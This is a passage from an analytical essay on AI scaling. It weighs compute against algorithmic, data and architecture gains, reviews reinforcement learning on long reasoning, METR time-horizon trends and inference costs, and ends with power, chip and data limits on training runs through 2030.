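If the strict version is right, the full plot would show old and new models on one curve, with the 2026 models much further to the right. If the middle version is right, each year's models would have a lower loss than the previous year's at the same compute, by a fairly steady amount. A forecaster could then extend both the growth in compute and the yearly gain from better methods. One sudden drop followed by little change would fit the middle version less well, since it would suggest that progress had depended on a particular discovery or a backlog. The broad version fits all of these patterns. The results would count against it only if the loss stopped falling well above any plausible floor, despite more compute and continued research.

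Even this plot would leave some ambiguity. The compute for a final training run excludes the experiments that led to it and the generation of synthetic data, both of which Kaplan still considers important uses of chips. And if some methods work only at scale, the gap between an old recipe and a new one will depend on how much compute is used to compare them. Davidson has asked companies to publish data that would help with this. The most useful experiment would be to train one series of small and medium-sized models with OpenAI's 2023 recipe and another with its 2026 recipe, then test both on the same code. OpenAI could then extend the older curve to the compute used for GPT-6.2 Astra and estimate how much of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have come from more compute alone.

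## How much past progress came from new methods

Outside researchers have run small versions of that experiment, training models with old and new methods to measure how much compute the new ones save. Their estimates range from almost nothing to a factor of thousands, largely because some of the most valuable methods help small models very little.

### Methods that let models grow

The strict version of the claim is that progress came from computing power, while critics of scaling give more credit to new methods. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that the two can't really be separated, because scaling works only once the training objective, the text, the architecture, the optimiser and the computing infrastructure are all good enough. A serious fault in any of them can waste the extra compute. Making a network bigger is such an obvious thing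 to try that researchers would have discovered scaling much earlier if it worked automatically.

New methods made it possible, for example, to train deeper networks. During training, the error signal travels back through every layer, and in a plain stack each layer rescales it. If each of 100 layers shrinks the signal by a tenth, about 0.003% of it reaches the first layer, which then learns almost nothing. If each layer enlarges it by a tenth, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training breaks down. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total, keep the signal usable through many more layers. Recurrent networks, the main language models before the transformer, had a similar problem with long texts. They read one token at a time, and the error signal faded on its way back to the earlier tokens. Attention reduces this problem by linking distant tokens directly.

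In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge concludes that the main purpose of architecture research is to find and remove the next obstacle to making models larger.

Most estimates multiply the quality of methods by the amount of compute, as Cotra does with compute multipliers, so doubling the quality of methods always doubles the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the opposite extreme, in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose methods stand at 3 and compute at 10, in arbitrary units. Doubling methods to 6 then doubles capability, but if compute were only 3, the same doubling would add nothing. If real progress works anything like this, no single percentage can describe how much of it came from methods.

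We can still ask what would have happened if companies had kept using their 2019 methods while continuing to buy chips. To answer that, we need a way to express improvements in methods as equivalent increases in compute.

### Measuring a method in compute

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the new method's gain is 3.

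That factor can change with scale. The table compares two invented methods with an old recipe, in arbitrary units of compute.

| Reducible loss | Old recipe needs | Method A needs | Gain from A | Method B needs | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 625 | 16 |

Method A is scale-independent because it shifts the scaling line sideways on a graph with logarithmic axes, while Method B is scale-dependent because it makes the line steeper. A laboratory that tested both with one unit of compute would keep A and discard B.

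Method B can also make one invention look like steady progress. Suppose a company adopts it in 2020 and trains with 1 unit of compute that year, 25 in 2021 and 625 in 2022. The company's methods become four times as efficient every year when measured against the old recipe, although the company has invented nothing since 2020.

### An early estimate: halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a modified Chinchilla formula to results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. In the modified formula, each weight and each token counted for more every year, at a constant rate of growth, as methods improved. The paper estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

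At that rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and scaling accounted for an estimated 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance. The transformer alone improved performance by about as much as a 7-fold increase in compute would have, though the interval for that estimate ran from 3 to 46.

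The team did not directly observe a gain close to 22,000-fold in its data, and it could not separate the effect of better text from that of better use of text. It also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the people behind the estimate, accepts that this might have inflated the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The essay's guess is a tenfold gain each year, with a range from 2 to 50, once later training stages are included. It notes that this looks odd, because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would then be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though the two designs are not that different.

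### Taking the transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at MIT, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a very small transformer, with 3.6 million weights, and swapped out its modern parts one at a time. Most of the gains were less than twofold. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, a newer activation function (one of the simple functions inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and different schedules for the learning rate made almost no difference.

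The gains from individual parts did not multiply either. The separate tests implied that reverting four parts at once would reduce the gain by a factor of 3.55, but the actual reduction was only a factor of 1.33. The researchers attribute this to how well the parts suit each other, just as a Model T engine probably works better in a Model T than in a modern car.

They then compared scaling curves for three designs: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with 2017-style parts, and an LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017. The fitted exponents for compute were 0.093, 0.089 and 0.067. The two transformers' lines are nearly parallel, so the changes since 2017 act like Method A. The LSTM's line is much flatter, so the transformer acts like Method B. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times its compute to reach 4.4. Extending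 the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77. The ratio of the exponents implies that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and reached a total gain of 3,360. That is the product of three factors:

- 352 for replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by the advice of Kaplan and colleagues
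- 3.7 for dividing compute between model size and text by the Chinchilla rule instead
- 2.6 for everything else they counted

The first two grow with scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20.

The earlier estimate is still 6.5 times larger than 3,360, which itself depends on a very long extrapolation from runs that took three days on eight old chips. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would fall to 485 or rise to about 36,000. An LSTM might also scale better if researchers tuned it as carefully as they have tuned transformers. I trust the direction of the result much more than the number.

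The paper may also understate how many methods depend on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts layers as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that puts the gain at 7x with 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20x with only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

### Last year's recipe or last decade's

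The baseline determines how much this distorts a measured rate of progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, and works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. That is about 3.3 times the compute the new model used, so the company reports a gain of 3.3.

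Some of that gain exists only because compute tripled. To remove that part, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match this smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

Davidson concludes that this bias is too small to matter much to whether AI research could keep speeding up with a fixed stock of chips. That seems plausible for a company that measures its progress every year. The conclusion doesn't extend to public estimates that span a decade, because they compare today's models with methods from a time when training runs were thousands of times smaller. This matters for forecasts of such a speed-up, because in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether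 it would happen, more than every other input combined.

### Better text or better networks

In September 2026, Patel and J. Han measured the effect of better text, which none of these studies had done. They picked one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger set whose makers trained a classifier to pick out useful pages. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

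At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest compute budget tested, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, or about 1.5× per year. Moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7×, or about 1.24× per year.

The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, so a better recipe helped largely regardless of the text it was trained on. Giving each recipe and each text collection a fixed number of points and adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. But this does not mean that the separate gains can be multiplied. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, whereas the measured gain from both together was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

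Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training text explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. A raw web crawl contains mathematics and computer code, but a model trained on it learns celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums long before it learns serious mathematics. If developers raise the share of mathematics in the training text, a much smaller model can learn it.

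Patel and Han's result may still overstate how much text matters at the frontier, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gives as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models. Filtering helps a small model a great deal because it has no capacity to spare for junk. A large model can tolerate mediocre text, and heavy filtering might mean training on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

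The experiment also undervalues changes to the model. Several of them are meant to prevent large training runs from failing, so they don't help a run that would have succeeded without them. Patel and Han acknowledge this. Like Millidge, they think the main contribution of model research was to make it possible to use more compute.

The ranking of training datasets also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than those trained on the much smaller OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly concern ordinary English prose. The datasets could have ranked quite differently on programming tests.

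### If methods had stopped in 2019

Small-scale evidence suggests that a laboratory still using its 2019 model recipe in 2025 would need 3.7 times as much compute to match newer methods. That is less than a year's growth if compute grows fourfold a year. GPT-3 also suggests that scale mattered more than new methods, since it was mostly a much larger GPT-2.

The laboratory would have lost more by dividing its compute badly between model size and training data. Following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues would have wasted more compute with each larger model. Gundlach and colleagues put the loss at a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Repeating their calculation at 10²⁵ FLOP gives 46, or about 17 with the refitted Chinchilla constants. Even a factor of 17 equals two years' growth in compute. Relying on the 2019 text would also have been a problem, because Chinchilla trained on over 150 times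 as many tokens as OpenWebText contains.

All of that assumes the older methods would have kept working. Millidge lists several reasons to doubt it. Attention compares tokens by multiplying long lists of numbers. In bigger models, the results can grow too large for the chip's arithmetic, and the loss suddenly jumps. Normalising the numbers first fixes this, although it barely changes the loss of a small model. Long texts would also have been a problem, because early transformers had to fetch a huge amount of data from memory for every token they generated.

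Compute-equivalent gain can't measure this kind of failure, because it is undefined when the old method can't reach a given loss with any amount of compute. If methods had been frozen, I suspect progress would have continued for several more years, each more expensive than the last, and then stalled in a way that looked to outsiders like a limit of deep learning.

### How far models have moved from the transformer

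The leading open models of 2026 still alternate attention with ordinary feed-forward layers, as the 2017 transformer did. Developers have changed nearly everything else about the design. The table lists the main changes Millidge describes, though few models use all of them.

| Part of the network | Original transformer | Newer design | Obstacle it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | Every token uses every weight | Mixture of experts | The cost of running a bigger model |
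| Stored data for attention | A separate set for each attention head | Heads share a set, or the model compresses it | Memory traffic while writing |
| Tokens that attention reads | All earlier tokens | A selected few (sparse attention) | The cost of long texts |
| Type of layer | Attention throughout | Some attention layers replaced by state-space layers | The cost of long texts |
| Attention scores | Unnormalised | Normalised | Unstable training |
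| Path between layers | One running total per token | Several in parallel (hyperconnections) | Limited room for information |

Among new methods, mixture of experts has probably changed the scale of models the most. The largest models that use every weight for every token have hundreds of billions of weights, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 combined this design with compressed attention data. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which doesn't use mixture of experts, took 31 million on more powerful chips. Differences in training text may account for some of that gap.

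Small tests can miss a method's benefits. Josephson and colleagues tried an early form of sharing stored attention data on a model with 165 million weights and found that it saved no training compute. Large models share this data anyway because it saves memory.

Long texts are harder to process because ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Sparse attention uses a small network to select which tokens the main attention processes. The small network still has to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the hundredfold growth remains, but each comparison takes much less computation. Millidge expects this to allow texts of over 10 million tokens.

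State-space models replace attention with a summary of fixed size that they update after each token, so processing ten times the text takes only ten times as much computation. Unlike older recurrent networks, they can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. But a fixed summary can't hold everything in a text that keeps getting longer. Millidge therefore thinks state-space layers can't fully replace attention for reasoning over long texts. Developers usually combine the two.

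Designs without standard attention come fairly close to transformers at predicting text. In the scaling curves published with Mamba, a state-space model, the compute needed to reach a given loss varied only about sixfold across two transformer recipes and three of these designs, and the curves rarely crossed. The models were modest in size, however, and average loss is a poor measure of how well a model uses very long texts. No design without attention has yet matched the best transformers and hybrids at the largest scale.

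### Which version the history supports

The strict version describes past progress poorly. Companies changed the training text, how they divided compute, and most parts of the network, and nobody has shown that the 2019 recipe could have used today's compute budgets. The best evidence for the strict version is that old and new transformers have nearly equal scaling exponents, but those exponents were measured on tiny models.

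The middle version fits pretraining since 2017 well. The network architecture stayed in the same family, and most of the improvements were modest and fairly frequent. Millidge noticed larger changes in 2025, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and a new optimiser called Muon, but these are still refinements of the existing method. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning is a bigger departure, and these studies don't cover it.

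The middle version looks weaker if the period starts before 2017. Someone who held it about LSTMs in 2014 would have bet on networks that, if the extrapolation is right, needed roughly 1,300 times as much compute as the transformer by 2023. Compute growing fourfold a year would take about five years to cover that gap, so the forecast would have been very late even if LSTMs had kept scaling. The broad version holds for the whole period, since LSTMs are also neural networks trained by gradient descent.

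A forecaster who relies on the middle version should be careful about multiplying growth in compute by a separate yearly gain from methods, because much of the measured gain came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. If spending on compute levels off, the apparent progress in methods will probably slow too, even if researchers have as many good ideas as before.

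## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further ways to scale

Those estimates of progress leave out reinforcement learning (RL) on long reasoning, the biggest addition to the training recipe since GPT-3. RL gave OpenAI two new uses for chips, in training and in answering questions, while its pretraining loss was barely changing.

### How practice on checkable problems works

Take the question "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5?" The answer is 15. One round of training on it goes like this:

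1. The model writes 16 attempts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 15 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
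4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) start from a method much like this one, with 48 problems in each batch, and repeat it for thousands of steps.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If it answers at once, it has very little computation in which to count the numbers, and it will often guess wrong. If it works through the possible first digits, it can find five numbers starting with 1, then four, three, two and one, and add them up. Attempts like this are right more often, so training makes the model more likely to list cases. Training also makes it more likely to check a result or start again after a mistake, for the same reason. These habits take more tokens, and the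 attempts can grow so long that training becomes unstable. Khatri and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off at about 12,000 tokens and make the model answer.

The method depends heavily on pretraining. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one success in about 15% of such groups. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will contain a success. So RL begins by strengthening what the pretrained model already does occasionally. Raschka similarly says that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

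### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow, according to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026). It released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 that December, without publishing the training method. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the method as some combination of RL on automatically graded problems and extra training on high-quality data.

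The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In its R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school math students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

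R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 chip-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Other companies had plenty of room to use more compute for RL. OpenAI used over ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining.

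### Same loss, different scores

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is still the clearest evidence of what these later stages add. Kaplan published scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index alongside the company's loss curve, and 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own units) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
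| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

When Epoch AI launched its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that also holds for Anthropic's version, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would roughly mean that o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could.

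GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because it was mainly a bigger model. Toby Ord says its pretraining compute rose another tenfold, and it beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Reinforcement learning produced a gain more than twice as large. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model with low loss usually has at least some minimum level of ability, but one with high loss may still be very capable.

RL may not account for all 22 points. Companies often add a stage between pretraining and RL that trains the model to predict large amounts of synthetic reasoning. Beren Millidge estimated on a September 2026 podcast that this stage takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. o3 also generated thousands of tokens of reasoning per question, which raised its score but made it more expensive to run than GPT-4o on the same test.

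The comparison is evidence against the strict version as it stood in 2023 and for the broad one. The middle version is harder to judge. RL was an old technique that companies had already used to make chatbots helpful, so its use for reasoning looks like an ordinary improvement. But OpenAI took more than a year to get from its first convincing results to a product, and most of its progress then depended on that one change. A forecaster in 2023 who assumed a steady supply of small improvements would have been roughly right, but for the wrong reason. On balance, the episode supports the broad version more than the middle one.

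### A scaling curve with a ceiling

By the end of 2024, RL was part of the recipe. A company that wanted to scale it needed to know how much more compute would help, and RL had no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent over 400,000 chip-hours looking for one. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems, and regularly measured how often the model solved those. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

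R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts out solving 20% of problems, has a ceiling of 60%, reaches the midpoint between the two at 2,000 chip-hours and has a B of 1. It solves 40% of problems after 2,000 chip-hours, 56% after 20,000 and just under 60% after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 percentage points, while the second adds about 3 and takes ten times as many extra chip-hours.

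The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the results closely followed the forecast. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it up to 16,000 hours and also predicted the results well up to 45,000. Both extrapolations are short compared with the 300-fold one that Delphi's developers made for pretraining loss. They are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but they are weaker evidence about RL with a thousand times the compute.

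The best recipe, which the team named ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61% on the held-out problems. Most of the design choices they tested changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling, though a few changed both. Using more precise numbers in the network's final calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because it reduced slight differences between the probabilities computed by the chips that generated the attempts and the chips that updated the weights. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that tested only at small scale would have picked the wrong one.

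The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so the 61% ceiling does not apply to RL in general. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a passage added later, identifies model size as the most important way to raise performance. The mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

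So with everything else fixed, adding RL compute eventually stops helping, and the gains end much more abruptly than they do in pretraining. This limits anyone who hopes to scale RL alone, but it matters much less for the strict version as it stands in 2026, which allows companies to enlarge the pretrained model and the RL stage together. They would also need harder problems, since a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves.

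### How much can a model learn from one bit?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord doubts that RL can replace pretraining as the main source of progress, because it gives the model so little information. In pretraining, each token of text provides up to 16 bits of information about what the model should have predicted. In RL, the model might write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit, indicating whether the answer was right. By that count, RL supplies up to 160,000 times less information per token.

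The result of an RL attempt usually carries less than one bit of information, since it carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average result carries 0.08 bits. Longer tasks provide even less information per token, since an agent might write a million tokens over a day's work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. If the argument is right, RL gets less efficient just as companies try to use it for the long tasks that matter most economically.

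But the bit count greatly exaggerates how much pretraining teaches. Most of the information in a typical token is useless to a model. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, about 92% of the remaining loss at Chinchilla's scale was uncertainty that no model could remove. In the discussion that 张 summarises, Millidge argues that a model learning to imitate written reasoning has to match every token, including arbitrary choices of wording that obscure the few tokens that matter. The single bit from RL indicates whether the answer was correct, which is what the developer cares about.

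Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said in the same discussion that RL changes the weights only slightly. This helps a model keep its older abilities but also limits how much new knowledge RL can add. That fits Ord's calculation quite well. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether a model needs much new information at this stage or already got most of what it needs from pretraining.

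How well RL works on long tasks depends a lot on whether skills carry over from shorter ones. O'Neill thinks they do to some extent, and that this is one reason RL produces steady progress overall even though success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%. If a model can learn to check its work on ten-minute problems and then do the same on ten-hour ones, companies can avoid paying for a million tokens per bit. Otherwise, Ord's argument becomes a serious obstacle. RL's good results so far don't settle whether skills carry over well enough, because developers could choose the tasks on which RL works best.

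### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If RL opened a new way to scale, AI should have started improving faster when the reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures. For each measure, it fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier models' results and compares how well each predicted later results, mostly over the following six months.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
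|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A wide mix of benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks, by the time they take people | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Several sets of maths problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the first three measures, fitting separate straight lines to the ordinary models and the reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or accelerated continuously.

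WeirdML V2 may be an exception because recent RL has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. But the pattern is what we would expect if RL caused the acceleration, because progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way, so these trends are an unreliable basis for forecasts about jobs such as management or teaching.

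The three positive results are also less independent than they look. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon could come from a shared measurement flaw. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, and developers then train for the kinds of tasks in them. Two indices built from such tests might both accelerate even if general ability did not. This is hard to rule out, but o3 scored so much higher than GPT-4o on so many tests that a measurement flaw probably doesn't explain all of it.

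### What METR's doubling times imply

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted a possible speed-up in 2024 based on only a few models. In 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, it found that newer models' horizons were doubling every three to four months, depending on which models it included. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, compared with eightfold for every four months and 16-fold for every three.

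The faster rate might be temporary. If a company initially uses 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, it can increase its RL compute 27-fold before the two are equal, and its total training compute only about doubles. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would then require more than five times as much total training compute. RL progress should therefore slow once RL takes up a large share of the budget. The later training stages already took up a large share by 2026.

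Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, they would end up about 11 times as long as they would have at the old rate. If growth then returned to the old rate, AI would stay about two years ahead of the original trend.

The slowdown had not appeared by spring 2026. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more. These results imply that the time horizon doubled at least every three months, although two models are a poor basis for a trend. Mythos Preview was also near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and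 colleagues, 2026) reported in November that measurement was getting harder.

This also doesn't prove that more RL would still bring large gains. Pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, so better pretraining may have made up for smaller gains from RL. To separate the two effects, a company would need to publish scores for several models with the same pretrained network and different amounts of RL.

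### Who pays for the longer answers?

A company pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. If new models score better mainly because they write more, each advance makes AI more expensive to use, and progress will slow when customers refuse to pay. Ord thinks most of the gains from RL have come this way, by letting models make productive use of longer reasoning. He accepts that RL also improves answers of a fixed length, but thinks the improvement is too small to drive AI progress. He therefore expects slower progress than people who extrapolate from recent scores, and has argued that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people do.

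*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. A fuller Redwood analysis supports this view using the cost of running models on METR's tasks. A comment on the first piece suggests checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

That comparison matters more than whether costs are rising. Longer tasks are worth more, so an AI can cost more per task and still be a good deal. Suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks for $2 each, and a person charges $100 an hour. If the cost per task doubles each time the horizon doubles, a two-hour task costs $4 and the AI stays at 2% of the human price. If the cost quadruples each time, the AI's hourly price doubles, and after six doublings it reaches $128, more than the person charges. If the horizon doubles every four months, that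 would take two years.

Ord and Redwood could both be partly right. The first model to complete a difficult task may need a lot of reasoning, while later models do the same task at much lower cost. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, a task that costs twice the human wage today will cost the same as the human wage in about four months. High inference costs would then delay the economic effects of each new ability without stopping progress. These costs matter more if companies need to run huge numbers of expensive agents at once, for example to automate their own research.

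The METR researchers' hypothesis that OpenAI's models first improved mainly in their use of long reasoning gives some support to Ord's argument. But training can also teach a model to use its tokens better, which could raise its scores without increasing the number of tokens or the cost.

Of Epoch AI's measures, WeirdML V2 comes closest to testing progress at a fixed budget, because every model gets the same five attempts. Scores on it kept rising at about the same rate after reasoning models arrived. This fits Ord's view that RL has brought smaller gains where models can't do more work. The evidence is weak, though, because the test limits the number of attempts but not the length of the reasoning before each one. A better test would run every new model at several fixed costs per task, from a few cents to a few hundred dollars, and track how quickly scores rose at each cost.

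## Whether data, chips, power and money allow further scaling

A company can use more compute for pretraining, RL or long reasoning only if it can get the chips, electricity and money, and for pretraining it also needs text. Whether it can get these resources is a separate question from whether present methods would improve with more of them. Suppose OpenAI wanted to train a model with 100 times the compute of its largest so far, but no utility could supply the power until 2035. Progress might slow sharply, and many people would say deep learning had reached its limits, but the delay wouldn't show whether the larger model would be better.

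### The 2024 benchmark

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible by the end of the decade. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Sevilla and colleagues checked whether any of four possible constraints would prevent this. They counted chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard.

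| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Fixed mainly by signal delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

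Latency can limit training because gradient descent takes its steps one after another, and each step has to wait for signals to travel between chips. If a company linked American data centres with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, sharing the results of one step would take at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run could fit about 240 million such steps. At 60 million tokens per step, that would be enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency is far from limiting training today.

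The team expected power to run short first, and chips next. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 had needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation, but better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would together cut the power required by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

### Where the inputs stand in late 2026

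Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), slightly faster than the 2024 study assumed. The largest run Epoch AI listed as known in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one such estimate for Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud: about 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of their top speed, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The 2024 trend would have reached 1.2 × 10²⁷ by now.

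That agreement may be misleading. McCandlish said most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and an estimate based on available hardware shows only how much computation a company could have used. The largest models may be exceptions to McCandlish's statement, or Anthropic may have used its chips for something else.

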